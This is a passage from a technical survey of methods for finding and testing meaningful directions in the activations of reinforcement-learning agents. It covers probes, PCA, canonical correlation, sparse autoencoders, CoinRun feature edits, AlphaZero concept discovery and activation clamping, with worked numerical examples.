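A value probe may also track a quantity that is merely correlated with value. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied an agent that plays a puzzle game by pushing boxes onto targets, and trained probes to predict the critic's output from the agent's hidden state. It concludes that two of the probes were probably measuring the number of squares the agent would step on, which almost fully determines the value. Such a probe predicts value well, but its direction would be more accurately labelled "number of squares left to cross".

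In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed another Sokoban agent for its future actions. For each square of the 8 × 8 board, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. This gives five classes, and the agent has 32 activations per square in each layer, so the probe needed only 160 weights. This probe and another for the agent's own future movements both performed far better than probes given only the board.

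The fitted direction may not be unique. If two features are always equal and the target is three times either one, the weights (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) predict the target equally well, but the agent's head may use only one feature. Even a perfect probe therefore shows that information is present in the activations but not that the agent uses it, as Sawant and Krejčí also stress.

### Differences between means

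A simpler method is to average the activations over each of two kinds of state, such as those where the goal is on the left and those where it is on the right, and subtract one average from the other. The resulting vector can be used directly as a steering vector.

Anything else that differs between the two groups ends up in this vector. If goals on the left are further away, the vector mixes side with distance. Matched pairs reduce this problem. For example, the cheese vector, which researchers used to steer a maze-solving agent, is the difference between activations with and without cheese in the same maze.

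Sampling noise is a particular problem in directions that vary a lot. In the two-feature example, suppose both features follow a bell curve and a researcher splits the states into those with above-average and below-average value. The true difference between the group averages is 0 along z₁ and about 1.6 along z₂. But with 25 states per group, the measured difference along z₁ varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2.8, so the vector will often point mainly along the irrelevant feature. With 2,500 states per group, the standard deviation falls to 0.28. Multiplying the vector by the inverse of the features' covariance matrix gives less weight to noisy directions and makes the method nearly equivalent to a probe.

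The method also finds nothing if the groups have the same average. For example, a feature that is +1 half the time and −1 the other half in one group, and always 0 in the other, separates the groups perfectly but contributes nothing to the difference between their averages.

### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis relates activations to a description of behaviour that has many numbers of its own. It looks for a direction *u* in the activations and a direction *v* in the behaviour whose projections correlate as strongly as possible:

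ρ = max uᵀΣ_XY v / √(uᵀΣ_XX u · vᵀΣ_YY v)

Σ_XX and Σ_YY are the covariance matrices of the activations and the behaviour, and Σ_XY contains the covariances between the two. After the first pair of directions, the method finds further pairs with lower correlations, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

Li and colleagues described each path through a maze as a small image that is brightest along the path and fades with distance from it. They compared these images with the centres of the matching loops in the agent's hidden space. The ten strongest correlations were above 0.7 for mazes and video games, and for two training methods. In an earlier study of similar maze agents, *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) found ten correlations above 0.8. They had also seen rings in PCA plots, but a ring in two dimensions cannot show whether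 the rest of the hidden space matches the behaviour, so they used this correlation method.

Canonical correlation analysis finds strong correlations in pure noise when it has too few samples. Given 100 samples of 60 random activations and 60 unrelated behaviour measurements, at least 21 of the correlations are exactly 1, because two 60-dimensional subspaces must overlap when only 99 dimensions are available. Li and colleagues avoided this by using 20,000 samples per setting and by reducing both tables with PCA first. But PCA can bring back the original problem by discarding a low-variance direction that carries value. In the two-feature example, canonical correlation with value picks out z₂ with a correlation of 1, but if PCA has kept only the first component, the correlation is 0.

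Li and colleagues also tested whether the need to output the right actions could explain their result. At each step, they drew a random vector and adjusted it until the agent's output layer chose the same action as the trained agent. The correlations collapsed after the first three. This rules out actions alone as the explanation. However, the random vectors carry information about the observations only through the action, so an untrained recurrent network that receives the same observations would be a harder test. Its state might encode much of the path even without training.

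Because the method can stretch or shrink each axis to improve the fit, high correlations don't show that the two spaces have the same shape. Li and colleagues therefore compared distances directly. The farther apart two paths were as images, the farther apart their loop centres tended to be in the hidden space. The correlation was 0.95 in mazes and 0.75 to 0.85 in Jumper, a platform game.

### Sparse autoencoders

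A sparse autoencoder looks for a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to a transformer agent that sorts shapes into four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines which bucket is right for each shape, and the agent has to infer the rule from whether its moves succeed. An encoder E turns the agent's 256 activations *z* into a code c = E(z), a list of thousands of numbers that cannot be negative. A decoder D rebuilds the activations from the code. The loss has three terms:

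‖D(c) − z‖² + β‖c‖₁ + α‖G(c) − ℓ‖²

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the entries of the code, which pushes most of them to zero, and β sets the strength of that push. The third, which standard sparse autoencoders lack, makes a linear function G predict the agent's action scores ℓ from the code. Tan and colleagues set α to 0.1.

For each known concept, such as "the agent chose bucket 2", they then selected every feature that was right at least 80% of the time when it was active. For the four buckets, at least one selected feature was active in every decision where the concept applied. But when at least one was active, the concept applied only 51% of the time, because the features' separate mistakes add up. For shapes, the two figures were 79% and 72%. The features match actions partly because the third term rewards codes that predict actions.

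With thousands of features, some will match a concept by luck. A feature that is active in only two decisions has a 1 in 16 chance of perfectly matching a concept that applies a quarter of the time. Researchers should therefore select features on one set of decisions and score them on another. Barez and colleagues list other failures, including features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when training starts from a different random seed. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* cites work finding that sparse autoencoders don't consistently beat simple linear methods at detecting known concepts.

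An agent can have thousands of features and still depend on few dimensions, because a small subspace can hold many sparse directions. Sawant and Krejčí describe this arrangement, called superposition, as a way for networks to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions. For example, five directions in a plane can be 72 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, projecting onto the five directions gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so a threshold of 0.5 identifies the active feature. PCA would find two dimensions and a sparse autoencoder would find five features, and both would be right. The scheme stops working when several features are active at once, because their projections interfere.

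The two descriptions are also compatible at the heads. A feature *j* with strength c_j and decoder direction d_j changes the output of a linear value head with weight vector *w* by c_j(w·d_j). Thousands of features can therefore affect the value through the single direction *w*. A related method, non-negative matrix factorisation, splits value attributions into a handful of parts rather than thousands.

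### Checks a finding must pass

All six methods return directions even for a network that has learned nothing, so the results need comparisons. The most basic is a test on new levels, because consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical and a random split of frames puts near-copies of the training data in the test set. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels.

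Accuracy also needs a reference point. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) studies agents in tasks governed by a hidden state and reports how far a probe improves on always guessing the most common one:

recovery = (accuracy − majority share) / (1 − majority share)

If one state occurs 90% of the time, a probe with 95% accuracy has a recovery of only 0.5. An agent's own play can make the hidden state easy to guess by keeping the task in a few states, so the same work also tests probes on random play.

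Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how much it can achieve by memorising. A probe with 512 weights can usually fit any labels for 500 observations exactly, but with shuffled labels it should do no better than chance on new data. For recordings of play, it is safer to swap labels between whole episodes, because two unrelated quantities that both change slowly can correlate strongly by chance. *When Does Reward Teach State?* uses a related check by Hewitt and Liang (2019), which trains a probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe learns them about as well as the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the agent.

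An untrained network with the same architecture shows what the input and architecture provide without training. McInroe and colleagues used this control in their robot-arm experiments. They also fed random inputs to the networks, but these inputs had no rewards attached, so this second control cannot test the ordering by reward.

Comparing probes on the agent's activations with probes that receive only the observation tests whether the activations add anything. When Bush and colleagues gave their probes a 3 × 3 patch around each square instead of the square alone, the probes on activations barely improved, while those on the raw board improved significantly. The agent had apparently already gathered the relevant information at each square. However, a linear probe on a small patch of the board is a weak baseline. A nonlinear model given the whole board might predict the agent's moves well,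 and would show how much of the plan can be inferred from the position alone.

The natural comparison for a set of *k* directions is *k* random ones, which can do surprisingly well. If an agent's features lie exactly in a 20-dimensional subspace, 20 random directions will almost certainly preserve everything a linear probe could read from all 512 features, so success with the 20 leading components would not show that those components are special. When the test changes activations, the random change should be the same size as the chosen one, as in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, because any large enough change may alter an agent's behaviour.

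The table shows what each method can establish once a result passes these checks. A candidate for intervention is a direction worth changing in a running agent to see whether the agent behaves differently.

| Method | Decodability | Variance explained | Candidate for intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a linear head | Exact, for that head's output | No | Yes, with a known effect on the output |
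| Principal components | Only with an added probe | Yes | Weak, since variance may be irrelevant |
| Linear probe | Yes, for the chosen label | No | Yes, but the agent may not use the direction |
| Difference between means | Only with a test on new states | No | Yes, but it may mix several causes |
| Canonical correlation | Yes, for combinations of behaviour measurements | No | Yes, as a small subspace |
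| Sparse autoencoder | Yes, feature by feature | Yes, for all features together | Yes, one feature at a time |

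## Can a person tell what the dimensions stand for?

A researcher who has found a few promising directions still has to work out what they stand for. Good play doesn't show that the directions have clear meanings, because an agent can behave identically whether or not they do.

### Rotated axes

Suppose the heads of a Breakout agent receive only two numbers. The first, h₁, is how far the ball is to the right of the paddle, and the second, h₂, is the ball's height. The score for "right" minus the score for "left" is 5h₁. A second agent has the same two numbers rotated by about 53 degrees:

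h₁′ = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂

h₂′ = −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂

To compensate, its head has the weights (3, −4) in place of (5, 0). Here are two states as each agent represents them:

| State | First agent | Score gap, 5h₁ | Second agent | Score gap, 3h₁′ − 4h₂′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 10 | (2, −1) | 10 |
| B | (1, 3) | 5 | (3, 1) | 5 |

The two agents have the same gaps in every state, so no measure of performance can distinguish them. Yet each number in the second agent mixes the ball's position with its height. The same argument applies in any number of dimensions, and to heads with hidden layers, as long as the head's first weights undo the rotation.

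Plain gradient descent doesn't favor any particular axes either. If the starting weights are rotated, it follows a rotated copy of the same path, and random Gaussian starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Meaningful axes in Todorov and Sabatelli's bottlenecks would therefore have been a coincidence, and they found none.

ReLU units break this symmetry because they act on each number separately, replacing it with zero if it is negative. In state A, a ReLU layer would leave (2, 1) unchanged but turn (2, −1) into (2, 0), and the second agent's gap would fall from 10 to 6. An encoder that ends in ReLU units can't produce the rotated features, so its individual units are better candidates for labels than the axes of a linear bottleneck.

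The shape of the data can be meaningful even when the axes are not. Rotation preserves distances, so states A and B are √5 (about 2.2) apart in both agents. It also preserves clusters and the order of points along a curve, such as the loop that followed location in Hawes and Nolan's track-running agent. However, distances depend on how each dimension is scaled. Doubling h₁ and halving its weight also leaves every output unchanged, but it moves A and B to about 2.8 apart.

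### Object detectors in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels, in which the agent must get past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end. In 2020, researchers trained a PPO agent on it for about 2 billion time steps. They then looked for meaningful directions in the third of the agent's five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels at each position on the screen. The only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, so the value output is roughly the agent's estimated chance of finishing the level.

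They worked in four steps:

1. They divided each value estimate among the activations *z* of the layer. If F is the part of the network that turns *z* into a value, the share of each activation is its own size times the average slope of F along the straight line from 0 to *z*. The shares add up to F(z) − F(0).
2. They collected the shares from a few thousand observations in a table with one column per channel, and put positive and negative shares in separate rows. They then applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table as a product WH with no negative entries. H contains a few directions, and W gives the strength of each direction in each row.
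3. They labelled each direction by looking at the patches of screen where it responded most strongly.
4. They tested two labels by removing the direction *v* from the input of the next layer, which amounts to multiplying that layer's weights by I − vvᵀ/|v|².

The averaging in the first step matters when the slope of F changes between 0 and z. If F(z) = max(z − 1, 0) and z = 3, the slope at z is 1, and multiplying it by z would attribute 3 to the activation when the output is only 2. The slope is 1 along two thirds of the line from 0 to 3 and 0 along the rest, so the average slope is 2/3, and multiplying that by z gives 2.

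Factorising shares of value instead of raw activations gives a channel no weight just for varying a lot. Requiring non-negative entries also rules out most rotations, because they would make some entries negative. The resulting directions nearly coincided with single channels, as one might expect in a network with ReLU units. On a typical screen, four of them picked out buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right.

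The labels explained some odd value estimates. In one frame, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin detector. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% when the agent, dressed in grey-blue, crouched and activated the buzzsaw detector. These examples are persuasive, but the researchers chose them after seeing them.

The edits were a better test. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by what it collided with:

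| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Here the labels predicted something new, namely which obstacle the edited agent would run into. The rise in collisions with right-moving enemies in the last row may be due to enemies that turned round. But the agent must also detect buzzsaws in ways that don't depend on this direction. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible, the original agent hit them in 32.20% of levels, so removing the direction did only about 39% as much damage. Further editing raised this to about 50% before it affected other skills.

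A correct label also doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the value. The buzzsaw direction sometimes raised the value at one position and lowered it at the next. The researchers' best guess was that the network divides an effect unevenly among correlated features. If the end of a level should add 2% to the value, and a coin and a long wall always appear there together, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall.

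### Does variety in training produce features with names?

CoinRun's game levels differ in the placement of objects, and the layer with nameable features was the one that located objects. The researchers therefore proposed that a network tends to form features people can interpret at a given level of abstraction, such as colours, objects or strategies, if and only if training varies enough at that level. A network trained on few game levels can memorise them, and the details it memorises need not correspond to anything a person would name.

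To test this, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two of the researchers then judged what share of each agent's eight features they could interpret, without being told how many levels it had trained on. The table shows averages across agents and judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
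| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is strong, but the ratings are subjective. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one judge could interpret 52.5% of the features and the other 8.75%. The judges could also partly guess the number of levels from how smoothly the value estimate rose, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They called the hypothesis highly unproven.

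Later experiments bear on the hypothesis only indirectly. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the far right. When other researchers moved it after training, the agent ran to the right-hand end and ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in more of the training levels made this failure rarer. The original levels had varied in many ways, but the coin had always been at the end. An accurate coin detector in the value estimate therefore doesn't show that the agent is heading for the coin.

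In another case study, networks learned to predict CoinRun's reward with low test error, but they represented the relevant features poorly and badly mispredicted the reward in unfamiliar conditions. A network can therefore perform well on familiar kinds of level without learning meaningful features. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a similar small network for the game Heist. It learned to play well only with an unlimited supply of levels, so there was no competent agent trained on a narrow range of levels to compare it with.

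### Clusters of similar situations

Since clusters survive rotation, one can look for meaning in how features are grouped and leave the axes alone. Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, did this with PPO agents for four games with generated levels. They added a small network that maps each feature vector to a point on a plane. Its training loss keeps the similarities between pairs of points close to those between the original features, where the similarity of two states falls with the distance *d* between them:

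similarity ∝ (1 + d²/20)^(−10.5)

The module also learns eight centres on the plane, and each state belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre. The cluster's number then goes back into the agent's features, so the policy can use it.

In Ninja, where the agent jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom, the clusters matched descriptions such as "walks on the ledge and prepares to jump to a higher ledge". Visual similarity doesn't explain these clusters, because their images looked less alike than those in an untrained agent's clusters. The average pixel distance between a state and the mean image of its cluster was 141 in the trained agent and 88 in the untrained one.

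However, these clusters come from an agent with the module. In a standard two-dimensional plot, the features of an ordinary PPO agent spread out without clear groups. The module's losses pull states in the same cluster closer together, and Zhang and colleagues found that the agent's own features became more tightly clustered too. The module makes an agent easier to describe and had little effect on scores in three runs per game, but these results are weak evidence that agents form such clusters without it.

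Fifteen people watched clips from the clusters in three games, with ten people per game. They rated from 1 to 5 how consistent the clips were, how well they matched the written descriptions and how useful they were for understanding the agent. The average ratings ranged from 4.1 to 4.5. But the viewers judged descriptions that the researchers had written, and they saw no randomly formed clusters or mismatched descriptions for comparison. Asking them to predict the agent's next move, with and without the cluster's description, would have been more informative.

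The clusters did lead to one new prediction. In Jumper, the agent looks for a carrot using a radar that shows the carrot's direction and distance. One cluster seemed to mean "touching the carrot below", but some of its states contained no carrot, so Zhang and colleagues suspected that the radar determined the cluster. They erased the carrot from an image in that cluster, and the altered image stayed in the cluster. This corrected the label, but they tested only one image. Changing the radar while leaving the carrot in place would have tested the new label more directly.

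### Matching features to known concepts

A more systematic approach is to write down candidate concepts and search for the best match. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for hidden units in agents that play Blackjack or land a simulated spacecraft. They treated a unit as active when its activation was above zero, and searched for a logical formula of up to five terms that was true in the same states. They scored each match by dividing the number of states where the unit was active and the formula was true by the number where at least one of these held.

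In Blackjack, one unit matched "the player's cards add up to 17 or more" with a score of 0.92. Its weights add 0.371 to the value of sticking and 0.157 to the value of taking another card, so it favours sticking by 0.214, which is consistent with good strategy. When Jiang and colleagues changed the player's total from 20 to 14, the unit switched off and the agent took a card instead of sticking.

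The formula correctly predicted the unit's response, but this doesn't show that the unit caused the change in action. Lowering the total changes the input to the whole network, and any reasonable Blackjack player would take a card at 14. The game also has at most 420 distinct states, so the sample of 10,000 left few unseen states to test a formula on.

Individual units can be as good as more elaborate features. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* describes training sparse autoencoders on the 32 channels that an agent for this puzzle game has per square. Every interpretable feature the autoencoders found was already present in a single channel. Their features for the agent's actions scored on average 5.9% lower than the channels on F1, a measure that combines how often a detector is right when active with how many of the cases it catches. Like the CoinRun directions,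 these channels suggest that a network's own units are sometimes the meaningful axes.

In the shape-sorting game that Tan and colleagues studied, the groups of autoencoder features matched to each concept were often active when the concept was absent. They were still informative. When a bucket's group was active, that bucket was the right label about half the time, whereas always naming the same bucket would be right only about 25% of the time if the agent used all four equally.

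Even so, the bucket labels add little, since some of the activations come from the very step at which the agent outputs its choice of bucket. Labels for strategies are more interesting. The game's two hidden rules send every shape to different buckets:

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

A single move is enough to reveal the rule, and the agent often starts by acting as if rule 2 applied. If the game rejects the move, the agent switches to rule 1. One feature was active at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle in bucket 1. These moves succeeded about half the time, as expected for a first guess between two rules, so "trying rule 2" is a plausible label for the feature.

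But Tan and colleagues based each of these descriptions on the 64 decisions where the feature was most active, and they did not change the features to see how the agent would act. If the label is right, the feature should stop being active once the agent knows the rule, even when the agent puts another circle in bucket 1. Checking this on new episodes would show whether the feature represents a guess or just the move.

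### Chess concepts without names

All these labels are human terms, and there may be no human term for what a very strong agent represents. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, is a good test case. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's activations, and that non-negative matrix factorisation found several factors that people could interpret. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

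They first ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. In a late layer with 16,384 activations, the activations for AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 dimensions and those for the human positions spanned 7,857. In the policy head, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw inputs spanned almost the same number of dimensions (728 and 730), so greater variety on the board doesn't explain the difference.

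Schut and colleagues took this as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human play. It is only a hint, because the rank counts every direction along which the activations vary, however slightly, and the number of directions is not the number of concepts. AlphaZero also trained on its own games, which could make its activations more varied on positions from those games even without new concepts.

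To find individual concepts, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, preferred different moves. From each position, AlphaZero searches ahead through many possible continuations. For the activations z⁺ along the continuation it chose and z⁻ along a worse one, they looked for a vector *v* that solves

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step

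The inequality needs a positive margin, since otherwise v = 0 would satisfy it. Minimising the sum of absolute values favours vectors with few non-zero entries, so the choice of axes matters. In the Breakout example, the absolute values of the weights (5, 0) sum to 5 and those of the rotated weights (3, −4) sum to 7, although the two sets of weights are equivalent.

Schut and colleagues then filtered the concepts twice. For the first filter, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this version improved more than it would have from training on random positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter kept a concept only if the main directions of AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better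 than the main directions of human games did, and it removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the remaining concepts, three or four each. They attempted about four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then attempted new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

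| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but if each concept counts as one observation, whole-puzzle gains and losses in that pattern imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is still likely to be real, but its size is very uncertain.

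It is less clear whether the grandmasters learned the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have looked harder for counterintuitive moves after seeing AlphaZero's solutions. They used random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison for the artificial student, but had no comparison for the grandmasters. A second group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles before the same final test would have distinguished between the two explanations.

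The grandmasters received no name or description for any concept. Schut and colleagues tentatively describe one concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces. In one of its puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn move, which makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. If the gain was specific to the concept, a person can learn to use a direction without being able to say what it stands for.

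An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), tests the method on known concepts. Schut and colleagues used labelled puzzles to find vectors for strategic themes, then shifted AlphaZero's activations slightly along them. This helped its network solve puzzles on the same theme, and the vectors that best separated new examples helped most. The method can therefore find directions that affect play, but this experiment did not cover the unnamed concepts that the grandmasters studied.

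### Building the meaning in

Designers can train parts of the network to represent chosen things instead of searching for labels afterwards. For example, *Efficient RL via Disentangled Environment and Agent Representations* (2023) introduced SEAR, which uses the robot's outline in the camera image and an additional training loss to separate features of the robot from features of its surroundings. SEAR outperformed leading model-free agents across 18 simulated environments with five robots, so the added structure did not lower returns.

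*DEAR* (2024) compares SEAR with DrQ-v2, a standard agent for image input, and with a new method, also called DEAR. Of the three, SEAR had the most parameters and took the longest to train per episode, while DrQ-v2 had the fewest parameters. SEAR's robot features and environment features also overlapped, which probably hurt its performance. A part of the network that designers have named "robot" can still carry information about other things, so built-in labels need testing too.

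The training objective can matter more than the structure. *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features* (2022) describes an encoder for random mazes that separates what the agent controls from what it doesn't. When the encoder was trained for 50,000 iterations without rewards, an agent using it played about as well as one whose encoder was trained together with a Q-network for 500,000 iterations. But the agent performed poorly when the encoder had been trained to predict which action led from one state to the next, instead of predicting the next state.

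A concept bottleneck goes further by giving each number that reaches the heads its own label. The training loss becomes

L = L_RL + λ Σ (hᵢ − cᵢ)²

where L_RL is the agent's usual loss, cᵢ is the correct value of concept *i*, and λ sets how strictly the numbers must match. This removes the freedom to rotate, because rotated numbers would no longer equal their labels. Someone has to supply the values, however. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Zabounidis and colleagues on concept layers for teams of agents, and by Ye and colleagues on reducing the amount of human labelling.

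How much performance drops depends on what the list of concepts leaves out. If a Breakout agent's bottleneck contains only the ball's position and height, the heads receive the same input for a rising ball and a falling ball at the same point, even when the two call for different moves. If the labelled numbers only have to match their concepts loosely, the agent can encode the missing information in them. It might represent a height of 5 as 5.01 when the ball is rising and 4.99 when it is falling. Performance would then recover, but the number labelled "height" would also encode the ball's direction.

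To measure how much the labels reduce performance, one could train three agents: one without a bottleneck, one with an unlabelled bottleneck of *k* numbers, and one with *k* labelled concepts. The performance gap between the first two would measure the loss from having few dimensions, and the gap between the last two would measure the loss from requiring those dimensions to match labels. Rounding the labelled numbers before they reach the heads would then show how much the third agent relies on information hidden in their exact values.

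## Do the leading dimensions drive behaviour?

Researchers test whether an agent uses a direction by editing its activations while it runs. This test is needed because a direction can have an accurate label and explain a large share of the variance without affecting the agent's behaviour.

### Why variance and decoding are not enough

*Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2023) shows that the leading principal components of a network's activity can account for almost none of its output. Two networks learned, from correct outputs rather than rewards, to produce a signal that rotates clockwise or anticlockwise depending on a cue. One started training with small output weights and the other with large ones. Their activity was about equally low-dimensional, with 90% of the variance in four principal components for the first network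 and five for the second. But the top two components reproduced the first network's output almost perfectly (R² = 0.99) and the second's hardly at all (R² = 0.005). It took eight components to reproduce the second network's output with an R² above 0.9.

The difference follows from how a linear output depends on the activity vector **x** and the output weights **w**:

z = ρ‖**w**‖‖**x**‖

Here ρ measures how closely the two vectors line up, from −1 to 1. Suppose the activity has length 10 and the output should be 1. If the weights have length 0.2, ρ must be 0.5, so the output depends on a direction in which the activity is strong. If the weights have length 10, ρ only has to be 0.01, so the output can come from a direction in which the activity has almost no variance.

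Decoding has a similar weakness, because a decoder can read a quantity from directions that the policy ignores. Three kinds of edit can show more. Clamping holds the activations' coordinates in a subspace at chosen values, to see whether behaviour follows those values. Removal replaces the coordinates with their average or with noise, to see whether the agent can do without them. A transplant, also called patching, copies the coordinates from another run, to see whether they carry specific information. If the columns of V are orthonormal directions that span the subspace, the transplant changes the activations *h* to

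h′ = h + VVᵀ(h_source − h)

and leaves everything at right angles to the subspace as it was.

### Clamping an agent's sense of location

Hawes and Nolan's recurrent agent, trained with PPO, shows how much such edits can add. The agent moves along a track of 200 units and can only go or stop. Stopping in the reward zone, between 95 and 105, gives a reward of 20, and an unnecessary stop gives a penalty of 0.2. Each "go" moves the agent forward by a random amount, which it observes as its speed on the next step. On cued trials, a signal also marks the reward zone, while on uncued trials the agent has to estimate its position by adding up its past speeds.

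The network has 512 recurrent units, followed by four more layers that lead to the action. Hawes and Nolan call their method the low-dimensional activity clamp. It works as follows:

1. They record the recurrent units for 5,000 time steps and compute the average activity *m* and the principal components, which form the columns of V.
2. At every step of a new run, they convert the activity *h* into component values, c = Vᵀ(h − m).
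3. They replace some of these values with chosen ones. Setting a value to zero holds that component at its average.
4. They convert the result back into activity, h′ = m + Vc′.
5. Both the later layers and the next recurrent update receive h′ instead of *h*.

The last step lets the edit affect the agent's memory as well as its current action.

Hawes and Nolan clamped the first two components, whose loop follows the agent's location, at values typical of one place while the agent kept moving. The agent didn't stop anywhere on the track when the values came from a place far from the reward zone, but it stopped all along the track when they came from the zone or just before it. Its behaviour therefore followed the location represented in its activity rather than its real location, as expected from the label. Even on cued trials, the agent responded to the signal only if the clamped location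 was close to the zone.

The agent needs more than these two components to play well, however. Hawes and Nolan kept only the leading components and set the rest to zero. Four were enough to track location, but with only those four the agent performed worse than usual. It needed 15 to earn over 99% of the reward, and more than 35 when they halved or doubled the range of speeds. Results were similar across 92 trained agents with different designs and random seeds.

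Clamping single components showed that the first, second and fourth were necessary both for reward and for decoding location. The third, which carries information about speed, appeared to matter only at unfamiliar speeds. Clamping the sixth, which explains 4.1% of the variance, reduced performance on uncued trials by 93% but hardly affected the decoding of location. The agent can therefore estimate its location well and still fail to stop in the right place. This experiment doesn't show what the sixth component contributes.

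A unit's weight in a component is also a poor guide to how much the unit affects behaviour. Hawes and Nolan silenced each unit's recurrent output in turn and measured how far the agent's most likely stopping place moved. Scaling the output of just eight units chosen by this measure shifted the agent's first stop predictably. They needed larger groups when they chose units by weight in a component.

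### Few dimensions of activity, many modes of connection

The agent's activity is a list of 512 numbers that changes at every step, while its recurrent weights are a fixed 512 × 512 table W that helps produce the next list. Activity can be nearly low-dimensional even if W is not. To study W, Hawes and Nolan used the singular value decomposition to write it as a sum of 512 parts, called modes:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

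Each mode projects the current activity onto one direction, *v*, and outputs a multiple of the result along another, *u*. The first two modes are much stronger than the rest, and their output directions are almost the same as the first two principal components of activity.

With only the five strongest modes, the agent still earned over 75% of the reward at the speeds it had trained on, though it stopped too often after the reward zone. It needed at least 224 modes, most of them weak, to earn over 99%, even though the activity these modes act on is mostly confined to a few directions.

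Hawes and Nolan traced this to error correction. They simulated movement at a constant speed, changed the speed for a single step, and compared the activity in the first two modes with the activity that an accurate location estimate would produce. The full network made an error on that step and corrected it on the next. When they cut the network down to two modes before the correction, the error remained. Four modes reduced the error, but they needed more than 224 to match the full network.

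Such errors matter because they can add up. On uncued trials, the last landmark before the reward zone is at position 30, where the agent leaves a region marked by a separate signal, and the centre of the zone is 70 units further on. An agent that misjudges each movement by 5% in the same direction would be off by 3.5 units at the centre and still stop inside the zone, but at 10% it would be off by 7 units and miss.

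Edits to the connections between modes support this account. At half the usual speeds, reward on uncued trials fell to zero when Hawes and Nolan removed the effect of either of the first two modes on itself, or when they removed enough of the inputs from later modes to the first two. Removing the inputs to later modes had almost no effect.

They found the same division in a two-dimensional maze, where the first two components held 66% of the variance. With 64 modes, the agent earned as much reward as the full network, but it took less efficient routes, and its location was harder to decode.

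These counts come from removing modes from a network that had trained with all of them, so the task itself may not require the 224 modes this agent needs. A network limited to a few modes from the start might learn a different solution, just as agents learned to play through Todorov and Sabatelli's bottlenecks.

### Loops in the memory of recurrent agents

The track agent's loop follows its position within a trial. The closed loops that Li and colleagues found in recurrent agents depend on a longer memory. These agents kept their hidden state across several episodes in the same maze or the same level of a game from Procgen, a set of video games with generated levels. After an agent found a good route, its hidden state followed the same loop in every later episode.

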